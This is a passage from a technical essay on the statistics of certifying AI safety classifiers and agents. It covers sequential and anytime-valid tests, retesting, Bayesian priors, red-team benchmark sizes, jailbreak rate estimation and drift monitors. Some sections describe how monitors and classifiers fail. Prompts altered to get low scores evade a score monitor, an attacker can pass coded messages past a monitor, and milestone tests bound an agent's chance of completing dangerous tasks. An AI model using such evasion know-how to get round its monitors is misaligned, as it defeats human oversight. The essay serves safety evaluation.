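| 2.5% | 115 | 107 | 118 |
| 5% | 77 | 76 | 71 |
| Most cases possible | 132 | 138 | no limit |

Most of the saving is on good classifiers. Bad ones fail quickly under any of the plans, and for a classifier in the middle zone the SPRT takes slightly longer than the fixed plan. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with equally small risks needs fewer cases on average than the SPRT, but their proof covers only classifiers exactly at one of the two levels.

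The SPRT also has no maximum length. The test is still running after 132 cases about 18% of the time for a classifier with a 1% miss rate, and about a third of the time for one with a 2.5% miss rate. A tester who has only 150 harmful cases may prefer the double plan.

The tester also has to shuffle the cases before testing. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* assumes that defects occur randomly and independently. If the test file begins with 55 easy cases, a bad classifier can pass before it reaches a hard one.

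How much sequential testing saves depends on the fixed-sample plan it is compared with. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) considers AI agents that should follow a set of rules in 95% of sessions, where the test must rule out a rate of 85%. It reports that the SPRT needs roughly 58 sessions and a fixed sample needs 184. But the 184 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is much more cautious than an exact binomial plan. With both risks at 5%, the exact plan is (93, 8), so the saving is closer to 40% than to two thirds.

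The paper also reports a larger saving, from 18,445 sessions to about 300, for a margin of one percentage point. With a margin that narrow, the SPRT formula gives a number as low as 300 only when an agent that never fails is tested against a failure rate of 1%. An ordinary plan that allows no failures needs 299 sessions for the same test.

### Stopping when the results look good

Wald calculated the SPRT's boundaries so that a tester can stop at any case, but a fixed plan isn't designed for early stopping. Suppose a tester using (132, 3) looks at the results after 44, 88 and 132 cases. The plan allows one miss per 44 cases, and the tester passes the classifier early if it has fewer misses than that, meaning none at the first look or at most one at the second. A classifier with a 5% miss rate then passes about 18% of the time instead of 9.9%, because it has three chances to pass instead of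 one.

More looks increase this risk. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies AI systems that keep revising an answer until an automatic checker approves it, and proves a lower bound on the chance of a false approval. If every look has at least a 5% chance of a misleading result, regardless of earlier results, the chance of at least one misleading result in 60 looks is at least 95%. In an acceptance test, the risk rises more slowly because looks at a growing sample overlap, but it still approaches 100% if there is no limit on the number of cases.

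If the looks are scheduled in advance, the simplest correction is to divide the allowed risk among them. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (Foo and Chang, 2026) does this for medical risk models. In its simulations, an ordinary guarantee failed under repeated looks but held with the correction. The correction covers only the scheduled looks, so a tester who adds another has no guarantee.

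### Betting against a bad classifier

Anytime-valid tests allow the tester to look after every case and stop for any reason. A betting game explains how they work. The tester starts with $1 and bets, case by case, that the classifier will catch the next one. The odds are fair if the true miss rate is 5%. A catch multiplies the tester's money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and a miss leaves one fifth of it. At a miss rate of exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

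$$0.95 \times \frac{0.99}{0.95} + 0.05 \times \frac{0.01}{0.05} = 1.$$

If the classifier is at the rejectable level, the tester breaks even on average, and at higher miss rates the tester loses on average. The tester passes the classifier if the money ever reaches $10. For a bad classifier, the chance of this is at most 10%. If it were higher, a tester who stopped at $10 would end with more than the starting $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This result is Ville's inequality, and statisticians call the tester's money an e-process. The 10% limit applies to the whole game, no matter when or why the tester stops.

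The multipliers are the SPRT's increments in another form, with the sign reversed. Without a miss, the money reaches $10 after 56 catches, one more than the SPRT needs, and each miss again adds about 40 cases. What the tester gives up is a rule for failing the classifier, so a bad one usually keeps the game going until the cases run out. A good one may also need many more cases than in the fixed plan:

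| Cases available | Misses allowed by then | Chance that a 1% classifier has passed |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0 | 57% |
| 96 | 1 | 79% |
| 136 | 2 | 88% |
| 176 | 3 | 93% |
| 216 | 4 | 96% |

The fixed plan passes such a classifier 95.6% of the time with 132 cases. The betting test needs a reserve of 216 cases to match that rate, although it uses only about 89 of them on average. The larger reserve is reasonable if harmful cases arrive gradually and the service's operators want to act as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If all the cases are ready on the first day, the fixed plan is simpler and uses a known number of them.

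The size of the bets affects how long a good classifier takes to pass, but not the protection against passing a bad one. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked this in simulation with agents that succeeded exactly 80% of the time, the success rate the test is meant to rule out. They ran 8,000 sequences of 500 tasks for each of six bet sizes and allowed a 5% risk of false certification. The highest false certification rate they found was 4.7%. They also say a poor choice of bet can make certification 28 times slower. That figure comes from the same simulations, in which every certification was false, so we can infer little from it about how long a good agent would take to pass.

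The test by Bhardwaj and colleagues assumes that, whatever has happened so far, the next success is no more likely than the limit allows. They stress that results need not be independent, but clustered cases do violate the test's assumption. In the earlier example of attacks in ten near-identical versions, a classifier that misses 5% of attacks has a 74% chance of catching the first six, and in that case the tester's money passes $10 in the middle of the sixth. Betting once per attack instead of once per case fixes this.

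### When the tester chooses the next case

Red teams choose cases based on what they have already found, not at random. If a classifier misses a request in Welsh, the team will probably try more requests in Welsh. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extends the betting argument to this kind of search, in which the auditor may use all earlier results to choose each case. The first hypothesis tested is that the system meets a required score in every subgroup above a certain size, such as 5% of all inputs. The auditor bets against whichever subgroup looks weakest, and a large enough win shows that at least one such subgroup falls short of the required score.

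One experiment used science questions and a simulated system that was worse at chemistry. An auditor who knew about the weakness could prove it with roughly 15 to 25 questions. Another experiment used a language model that extracted social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The required level of agreement with people was 83%. The model agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. An auditor that learned as it went, without access to the category labels, concentrated on the weak categories and found the problem more often than fixed sampling strategies did.

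Such a test can fail a system quickly, but it can't pass one quickly. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the auditor has spent an agreed budget of cases, no anytime-valid test can have a better chance of correctly declaring a pass than its allowed risk of wrongly declaring one. The auditor might still find a weakness with the remaining cases. (In the betting test above, every case is a random draw from one population, so early results are informative about later ones.)

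A pass also depends on the auditor's skill. In the experiments, the fixed strategies often passed systems that had a weak subgroup, because they rarely tested that subgroup. The paper proves that a pass shows the system to be sound everywhere only if the auditor would eventually find any weakness that exists, and only as the budget grows without limit. Adaptive testing is therefore a good way to find reasons to reject a safety classifier, but the certified miss rate should still come from a random sample.

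### Resubmission and many candidates

Even a perfectly run test protects less if the developer can keep retaking it. A classifier at the rejectable level has a 10% chance of passing a plan with a 10% consumer's risk. If the developer can submit it ten times, each time on a fresh sample, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With three attempts the chance is 27%, and with twenty it is 88%. The chances are the same for a team that has no intention of cheating but retrains the classifier after each failure without improving it.

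Submitting many versions at once has the same effect. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated a company that wants to replace its current model with one of 100 candidates. The company would tolerate an average drop of 0.02 in the score, but every candidate had a true drop of 0.0205, so any release was harmful. The company tested each candidate on 2,048 cases, with a 5% limit on the risk of passing a harmful one. When it released any candidate that passed, it made a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

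The simulation is close to a worst case. The candidates were barely over the limit, so each passed about as often as a harmful model can, and their results were independent. Real versions of one model share many errors and tend to pass or fail together, so it is less likely that at least one passes by luck. But the inflation would have to shrink enormously before an uncorrected test became safe.

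Zhang and colleagues describe three remedies. Each requires the developer to freeze the candidates before the test.

The first is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed risk among the candidates and gave the 3.0% result. Ten classifiers would each need a plan with about 260 harmful cases, just as ten categories of harm would, but all ten classifiers can use the same 260 cases.

The second is to fix an order and test each candidate in turn at the full consumer's risk of 10%, stopping at the first failure. The service may choose any candidate that passed. This needs no correction, because a bad candidate can pass only if the first bad one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%. But an early failure leaves all later candidates untested, including good ones.

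The third is to pick the most promising candidate on separate development data and test only that one. The developer can then compare thousands of versions and still use the ordinary plan with 132 cases. This is probably the best choice for most teams, because they can freely reuse development data but not secret test cases.

None of these makes up for too little data. When Zhang and colleagues applied their procedure to small models that read handwritten digits, they had only 35 to 37 test cases per digit. Every candidate failed, and the procedure kept the old model each time.

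### Why reusing a test set is worse

A bad classifier has a 10% chance of passing on a fresh sample, however many times it has failed before, but the chance can rise to 100% if the tester reuses a sample. Suppose a classifier with a 5% miss rate fails with seven misses in 132 cases, and the tester sends the missed cases to the developer. The developer adds four rules, each written to catch one of those cases. On the same test set, the classifier now misses three cases and passes. If the rules match little besides those four cases, its miss rate on real traffic is still almost exactly 5%.

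The binomial formula applies only if the classifier does not depend on which cases are in the sample. Repeated tests on fresh samples meet this condition, so a developer can add up the risks of the separate attempts. Once the developer adapts the classifier to the test cases, the formula no longer applies, and there may be no way to tell how large the risk has become. Every later version inherits the changes, so the problem persists.

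Reusing a test set does harm through what the developer learns, so it is less dangerous if the tester reveals very little. If the developer hears only "failed" and testing ends at the first pass, the developer could have planned the whole sequence of versions before the first test. Dividing the allowed risk among the attempts therefore still works on a single secret set.

Revealing just the number of misses undoes this, and listing the missed cases reveals far more. If a failing classifier could plausibly have any of 12 miss counts, the developer could respond with 12 different second versions and 144 third ones, and the correction would have to cover them all.

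### Rules for repeated attempts

A service can avoid most of these problems by agreeing on a few rules before the first attempt.

1. Fix the score threshold first. Every threshold that the developer tries on the test cases is another candidate. If the developer really needs the test to choose a threshold, a fixed order makes this safe. The tester starts with the lowest threshold, which misses the fewest harmful cases, and moves up until the classifier fails. The highest threshold that passed then goes through one test for false flags, on harmless cases that played no part in the choice.

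2. Keep the test cases secret, along with the counts from failed attempts. Developers do need to see missed cases in order to improve the classifier. The tester can release them, but should then retire that test set and collect a new one.

3. Log every attempt, including those that the developer withdrew or interrupted. A developer who pulls a classifier after a bad start has used up an attempt. Private trials on the developer's own cases don't count, as long as none of those cases appear in the official test. The certificate should state how many attempts came before the pass.

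4. Share the error allowance among the attempts. Zhang and colleagues point out that the total risk stays within its limit if the shares are set in advance and add up to no more than that limit. The shares need not be equal. The chat service could give the first attempt a consumer's risk of 5%, the second 2.5%, the third 1.25% and so on. The sum never reaches 10%, however many attempts there are. The first attempt then uses the plan (181, 4) and the second (230, 5), so each failure makes the next test more expensive.

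5. Decide when a new allowance begins. If a developer could get one by renaming the classifier, the limit would mean nothing. The service could grant one allowance per year, for example, and count every version submitted in that year against it.

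## What a pass proves, and error rates too low to test

A classifier at the rejectable level has a 9.9% chance of passing the plan (132, 3). This consumer's risk differs from the chance that a certified classifier is bad, which is what someone reading a certificate wants to know. That chance also depends on what share of submitted classifiers are bad, just as precision depends on prevalence.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 classifiers, 800 good ones with a miss rate of 1% and 200 bad ones with a miss rate of 5%. About 765 good ones and 20 bad ones pass, so 2.5% of the certified classifiers are bad. If 800 of the 1,000 are bad instead, about 191 good ones and 79 bad ones pass, and 29% of the certified classifiers are bad.

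A service that has run many tests can estimate the mix of good and bad submissions from its pass rate. About 78% of submissions pass in the first case and about 27% in the second. Under a fixed plan, a low pass rate means that many submissions are bad, so each pass deserves less trust. The service can respond with a stricter plan. In the second case, lowering the consumer's risk to 1%, which takes about 260 harmful cases, would reduce the share of bad classifiers among those certified from 29% to about 4%.

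### From a prior to a posterior

Bayesian methods extend this calculation to any set of possible error rates and to the exact number of errors found:

1. Before the test, assign a probability to each possible miss rate. This is the prior.
2. Run the test and count the misses.
3. Multiply each prior probability by the chance of getting that count if the miss rate were true.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. This is the posterior.
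5. Add up the posterior probability of all miss rates above the limit.

With only two possible miss rates, 1% and 5%, the steps give these probabilities that a classifier is bad after passing (132, 3):

| Misses found | If 20% of candidates are bad | If 80% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 8% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 32% |
| 3 | 13% | 71% |
| Any pass | 2.5% | 29% |

If most candidate classifiers are bad, one that barely passes with three misses is probably bad too. This is another reason to print the number of errors on the certificate.

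The usual names for these probabilities come from JCGM 106, an international guide on measurement that the International Organization of Legal Metrology reprinted as OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It deals with single items, such as a voltmeter or a sample of waste water, that either meet a requirement or don't. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024) adapt its definitions to acceptance sampling, where the thing being measured is an error rate:

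- The specific consumer's risk is the probability that an accepted product is bad, given the number of errors found. The rows for 0 to 3 misses show it.
- The specific producer's risk is the probability that a rejected product is good, given the number of errors found.
- The global consumer's risk is the probability, before the test, that a product will be bad and pass. It is 2.0% if 20% of candidates are bad and 7.9% if 80% are.
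- The global producer's risk is the probability, before the test, that a product will be good and fail. In the same two cases it is 3.5% and 0.9%.

The last row of the table averages over all passing results. *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* (2024) calls this average a conditional consumer's risk.

Real miss rates can take any value, so statisticians usually describe the prior with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which has a mean of a/(a + b). After y errors in n cases it becomes Beta(a + y, b + n − y), so a and b work like counts of errors and correct decisions from earlier tests. Under Beta(1, 1), every miss rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With that prior, a classifier that passes with three misses in 132 has a 9.6% chance of a miss rate above 5%. With Beta(1, 49), whose mean is 2%, the chance is 1.8%.

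### A high consumer's risk in ISO 2859-1

Göb and his co-authors applied these definitions to 19 plans for lots of 1,200 items from the previous edition of ISO 2859-1, published in 1999. They called a lot bad if its defect rate was above the acceptable level (AQL). For lots that passed with exactly the allowed number of defects, the specific consumer's risk was high throughout, and close to 100% for the small samples that go with lenient AQLs. A prior that favored good quality lowered the risk, but it stayed high.

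The plan for an AQL of 1% shows why. It tests 80 items and allows two defects. If a lot passes with two defects, its sample defect rate is 2.5%, and with a Beta(1, 1) prior, the chance that its true rate is above 1% is about 95%. The standard allows this because its plans have to pass nearly all lots that are exactly at the AQL, and samples of 80 from such lots often contain two defects.

The finding therefore depends on counting everything above the acceptable level as bad. The traditional consumer's risk uses the much higher rejectable level. The chat service's own plan looks just as poor by the stricter definition. After three misses in 132, the chance that the miss rate is above 1% is about 95%, although the chance that it is above 5% is only 9.6%. A pass is good evidence that the miss rate is below 5% but hardly evidence that it is 1% or lower, so a developer who advertises the acceptable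 level as the certified one misleads customers.

### Plans designed from a prior

The draft report from ISO that covers AI classifiers describes two ways to design a plan from a prior. The first is risk-based. The parties set a limit on the error rate and a ceiling on the specific consumer's risk, and then calculate n and c. *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* does it in two steps:

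1. Find the smallest n for which a result with no errors brings the probability of a bad product below the ceiling.
2. For that n, find the largest number of errors that still keeps the probability below the ceiling. That number is c.

In the paper's example, a limit of a 10% defect rate, a ceiling of 5% and a consumer's prior of Beta(1, 9) give the plan (20, 0). This plan is hard on the producer because, even under the consumer's prior, there is a 32% chance that a lot will be good and fail. Changing the plan to (80, 4) lowers this chance to just under 20%.

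Göb and his co-authors doubt that anyone should design plans this way. They argue that producers and consumers have clear ideas about which error rates matter to their business, but not about particular error counts in a sample. They consider the traditional risks useful for designing a test and the specific risks useful for interpreting its result. This approach suits a safety classifier well, because the service can choose the plan (132, 3) without agreeing on a prior and still use a prior to interpret a pass.

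The second design is utility-based, and FAO's sampling guidance explains it in detail. Let B be the benefit from each item in an accepted lot, D the damage from each defective one and T the cost of testing one item. For a lot of N items with M defective ones, the utility is

$$U = \begin{cases} BN - DM - Tn & \text{if the lot passes} \\ -Tn & \text{if it fails.} \end{cases}$$

The designer picks the plan with the highest expected utility under the prior. If a defect does ten times as much damage as an item does good, accepting a lot has positive expected utility when its expected defect rate is below 10%. With D = 10B, T = 5B, the prior Beta(1, 9) and a lot of 100,000, the best plan is (175, 17), which accepts the lot if at most 17 of 175 sampled items are defective, or just under 10%.

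A utility-based plan, unlike a traditional one, depends strongly on lot size, because a wrong decision about a large lot costs more. With the same costs and no earlier test results, FAO's tables give (7, 0) for a lot of 1,000 and (21, 1) for a lot of 100,000. Some entries are "accept without testing" or "reject without testing". The second applies, for example, to a lot of 1,000 from an unknown supplier when a defect does 100 times as much damage as an item does good.

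Expected utility hardly changes between plans near the maximum, so FAO suggests taking a smaller plan whose utility is within 10% of the best, and replaces (175, 17) with (27, 2). But a lot with 20% defective items would almost never pass the first plan and passes the second about 7% of the time. Such lots are so rare under the prior that this barely lowers expected utility. Using this method for a safety classifier would also require an agreed value for the harm of a miss.

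### Can a producer buy a smaller test with a prior?

The more confident a party already is that errors are rare, the fewer cases it needs to test. In the example with the 10% limit, the consumer's prior led to 20 cases. A producer with the prior Beta(1, 26), who expects about 4% of items to be defective, needs only three. A Beta(1, b) prior counts as b error-free cases, and both parties need 29 in total, of which the consumer's prior supplies 9 and the producer's 26.

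The chat service needs 45 error-free cases, counting those in the prior, to be more than 90% sure that the miss rate is 5% or lower. If a developer persuades the service to adopt a Beta(1, 49) prior, that prior already counts as 49 error-free cases, so the classifier would pass without being tested.

Defenders of Bayesian plans have several replies. *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* gives each party its own prior and lets the consumer choose the plan. The producer may present a more optimistic prior, but the consumer can ignore it, especially if the producer has no monitoring data or past inspections to support it. When nobody has good data, an authority could set default priors, such as a "neutral" and an "optimistic" one. Göb and his co-authors likewise rule out arbitrary guesses and want the prior to come from past samples or structured interviews with experts.

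These replies are reasonable for a factory that has made the same part for years, but they are weaker for safety classifiers, because a classifier's track record usually comes from earlier versions and attackers change their methods. When one company both builds and approves a classifier, there may be no independent consumer to insist on a cautious prior. It seems safer to keep the prior out of the pass-fail rule and to publish, for several priors, the probability that a passed classifier is bad, as in the table above.

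### The rule of three

Even a perfect result leaves some doubt about the error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996, or about 3. So if a classifier makes no errors in 300 cases, its error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

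At the chat service, the rule affects misses and false flags very differently:

| Limit to demonstrate | Error-free cases needed | Time to collect harmful cases | Time to collect harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 82 years | 3 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 82,000 years | 8 years |

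The times are optimistic because they assume that the service finds every harmful exchange in its traffic. A busy service can test for very low false-flag rates, but testing for a miss rate below about 1 in 1,000 takes all the harmful exchanges from a month of traffic.

As with any zero-error plan, only an exceptionally good classifier is likely to pass. To have a 95% chance of making no errors in 3,000 cases, a classifier needs an error rate of about 1 in 58,000 or lower.

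### Kaur's limits on clean results

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to benchmarks of harmful prompts. Developers often cite a run with no harmful answers as evidence that a model is safe. The table gives the chance of such a run for several true harm rates. The first two columns match the sizes of the well-known benchmarks StrongREJECT and AdvBench, and the third matches the size of the largest suite in Kaur's audit.

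| True harm rate | 313 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73% | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 95% | 81% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a model is more likely than not to give no harmful responses on either benchmark. To bring that chance below 5%, a benchmark needs 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight suites has. At 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. Kaur assumed the harm rates and used only the size of each suite, so the results show what the suites could detect and don't measure any model. The suites also differ in purpose. XSTest, for example, tests whether models refuse harmless requests.

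Comparing two models takes more data than setting a limit for one. If one model answers harmfully 1% of the time and another 0.5% of the time, the eight suites would have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance takes about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Kaur then asks how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. The calculation compares a harm rate p with a safer rate rp, where r is usually one half. A clean result is less likely at the higher rate, by the factor

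$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n \approx e^{-np(1-r)}.$$

For 520 prompts, p = 1 in 1,000 and r = ½, this is 0.77. After a pass, someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the worse one only from 50% to about 44%.

If nobody can run more than N independent prompts, the formula gives the lowest harm rate at which a clean result can change the odds by a factor of 1/τ:

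$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N(1-r)}.$$

With N at 100,000, a clean result can halve the odds of the worse rate only if that rate is above about 1 in 72,000, and can cut them to a tenth only if it is above about 1 in 22,000. For rarer harms, no benchmark within the budget is informative enough, and Kaur recommends that developers admit this and name the other evidence they rely on. The boundary depends on the budget and on what counts as harm, and Kaur doesn't claim that any particular kind of harm lies below it. A judge who also counts borderline answers will find a higher rate, which can move a category above the boundary.

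Kaur's argument also supports the use of benchmarks. If the worse harm rate is 1%, we would expect about five harmful answers from 520 prompts at that rate. A clean result therefore favours the safer rate, and so would a single harmful answer, though less strongly.

### If the prompts are not independent

All these figures assume independent prompts. If the 520 prompts come in families of 25 variants, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, the design effect is 3.4, and the 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the harm rate is then about 2%, compared with about 0.6% for 520 independent prompts.

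Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the binomial formula is only a rough method, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own harm rate. At an average harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of a clean result on the 520 prompts is 86% by the rough method and 77% under the beta-binomial model, compared with 59% for independent prompts. Under the beta-binomial model, getting that chance below 5% takes about 6,100 prompts in such families, twice as many as with independent prompts.

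Published results rarely allow this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't say how many responses were harmful. A reader can estimate that between 0.3% and 3.1% of prompts sometimes produce a harmful response, but can't calculate the share of responses that are harmful, which is what users experience.

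The prompts must also resemble the traffic that the certificate covers. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This difference is expected because the benchmark prompts are meant to imitate attackers, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

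### One error in a billion

To demonstrate Levy and Perl's aviation limit of one in a billion with 99% confidence, a tester needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-10^{-9})} \approx 4.6 \text{ billion}$$

cases without a single error. At 100 harmful exchanges a day, the chat service would need about 126,000 years to collect them. Hoeffding's inequality leads to the two quintillion mentioned earlier:

$$n = \frac{\ln (1/0.01)}{2\,(10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}.$$

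That is 500 million times as many. The inequality has to hold for any error rate, including rates near 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample. It therefore gives no tighter bound for very rare errors, even though their counts vary little. A tester who uses it for low rates gets a simpler formula but needs a far larger sample.

Even 4.6 billion clean cases would not establish that the miss rate is within the limit, because the test could be flawed. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the sample left out a type of attack that the classifier always misses and that makes up 1% of harmful traffic. This possibility alone adds one in 100 million to the expected miss rate, which is ten times the limit, and testing more cases from the same source would not reduce that amount.

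### Tests that separate good from bad more sharply

Some tests provide more evidence per trial. Kaur considers a red-team campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If such a campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign would also succeed 85% of the time against a safe model, its failure lowers the odds only by a factor of 1.5. A red team's failure can therefore be weak evidence of safety even if the team would usually succeed against an unsafe model.

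These percentages are invented for illustration, and real ones are hard to get. The tester has to try the campaign on both a model known to be unsafe and an acceptable one. Kaur finds that laboratories often have suitable unsafe models but almost never publish the success rate. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the team chooses each prompt based on earlier answers.

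### Subset simulation

Structural engineers have long used subset simulation, which estimates the probability of a rare failure by breaking it into more likely steps. To estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000, they look for a mild form of trouble that occurs one time in ten, a worse form that occurs in a tenth of those cases, and so on. The probabilities of five such steps multiply to 1 in 100,000. With 20,000 samples for each step, the method takes about 100,000 samples, while direct sampling would take about 10 million for a relative error of 10%.

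The difficulty is to find a measure of how close a case is to failure. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, learn one from examples:

1. A model converts known failures and normal cases into lists of numbers.
2. From these, the tester builds a score that rises as a case gets closer to the failures.
3. The tester draws new cases, keeps the tenth with the highest scores and generates more cases that score at least as high.
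4. The tester repeats this until the scores reach the level of a failure, and multiplies the shares.

They first tried it on slightly altered images of handwritten digits. The average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with an older version of subset simulation, whose estimate was more than twice the true failure rate. But the true rate was about 0.4%, high enough to measure directly.

The second experiment tested jailbreaks of a small Llama model, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. SCARCE's estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28% either way, so this agreement doesn't show that the estimates were accurate to within 2.6%. The low rates were also partly the result of an assumption. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and Wang's team multiplied this by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as 1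 in 1,000, treating everyone else as harmless.

SCARCE works only if failures look different from normal cases in the model's internal representation and the tester has labelled failures to convert the score into a probability. The conversion did not carry over to another style of attack, where the error was about 42% before the team refitted the conversion and 2.9% afterwards. A tester cannot refit it for a kind of miss they have never seen. In a test of a guard, the judge should also be a different model from the guard.

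Wang and his co-authors prove that, with 95% confidence, SCARCE's estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. A safety certificate needs the opposite assurance, that the true probability is not far above the estimate. SCARCE is therefore better suited to finding out roughly how large a risk is, or which of two classifiers is worse, than to making a pass-fail decision.

### Testing each milestone separately

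Some dangerous tasks require an AI agent to pass a series of milestones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies such an agent. Testers start it from a prepared state at each milestone and see whether it gets past. If it never does, they want an upper bound on its chance of completing the whole task.

Testing milestones separately can greatly lower the upper bound on an agent's chance of completing the whole task. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues recorded ten failed runs at each of four milestones with two Gemini models. If the agent had instead failed the whole task 40 times, the 97.5% upper bound on its success rate would be 8.8%. With ten failures at each milestone, the worst case is an 8.8% success rate at each. If the successes are independent, the chance of passing all four in a row is then 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

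A deployed agent can try many times, so the result also depends on what it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts the agent can make before its chance of completing the task could exceed 1%, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt:

| After a failure, the agent | Attempts covered by the 40 failed runs |
|---|---|
| starts again from the beginning | 169 (185 by a computer-assisted proof) |
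| keeps the milestones it has passed | 10 |

The agent's chance of success grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts if it has to start again each time, but with about the fourth power of that number if it keeps its progress, because it can then work on one milestone at a time. The same test result therefore gives much more assurance about a monitor that shuts down a suspicious session and deletes its files than about one that only blocks the latest action.

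The calculation assumes that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this assumption. The calculation also assumes that the agent has no other route to its goal. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and colleagues, who found that estimates from milestones can be too low.

A shared cause of failure removes the benefit. Suppose an attacker has to get four messages past a monitor that cannot read a certain code. An attacker who knows the code gets all four through, so the chance of complete success equals the chance that an attacker knows the code, not that chance raised to the fourth power. Forty clean runs then support only the 8.8% bound, the same as 40 clean runs of the whole attack.

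## Keeping a certificate valid after deployment

Every sampling plan assumes that future cases will resemble the sampled ones. A test on October's harmful exchanges measures October's miss rate, and the service uses that rate as a forecast for November. The forecast fails if the traffic changes, if the developer updates the classifier or the model it guards, or if people learn how to get past the classifier.

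### Detecting a change in traffic

A service can look for changes in traffic without labelling anything by checking whether the distribution of the classifier's scores has changed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this on four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3. In each run, the classifier scored 500 harmless prompts and then 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks. A monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with those from the start of the run and raised an alarm if the two distributions differed too much. The study tested five kinds of change and repeated each combination of classifier, change and window size 20 times, for a total of 800 runs.

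The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run. Leong counted an alarm as valid only if it came after the change and the monitor raised none on a matching run without a change. By this standard, 694 alarms (86.8%) were valid. With the shorter window, these alarms came about 40 prompts after the change on average. The false-alarm rate on unchanged runs was between 2% and 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

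This was an easy test, because every prompt after the change was new and most were harmful. Leong points out that it measures whether the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss in accuracy. In a simulation that mixed harmful prompts into harmless ones, the monitor reached 80% detection only when harmful prompts made up 20% of traffic. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, reached 80% detection at 4% but needed about 930 prompts. Varied harmless traffic, such as code and creative writing, raised the score monitor's false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the monitor on that traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

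A score monitor is weakest against prompts designed to evade the classifier, which are the cases that matter most. Leong also used 22 harmful prompts altered to get low scores from one of the classifiers. Most scored like harmless prompts, so that classifier's monitor failed to detect the change in 38 of 40 runs.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) use the classifier's internal activations instead of its score to estimate the probability that a verdict is wrong. They trained one small probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" verdicts. Their monitor raises an alarm when doubtful verdicts become more common than in clean traffic. They tested it on Llama Guard 3 with ten harm categories, each left out of the probes' training, and ran ten simulated campaigns per category. In each campaign, after 2,000 clean items, the share of items from the left-out category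 rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000.

The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 campaigns, at a median share of 11.5%, and a false alarm in 14 of 90 clean runs (15.6%). A monitor that used only the classifier's scores also detected all 100 campaigns, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. The probes therefore gave a slightly earlier warning but also more false alarms.

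### What such an alarm means when harm is rare

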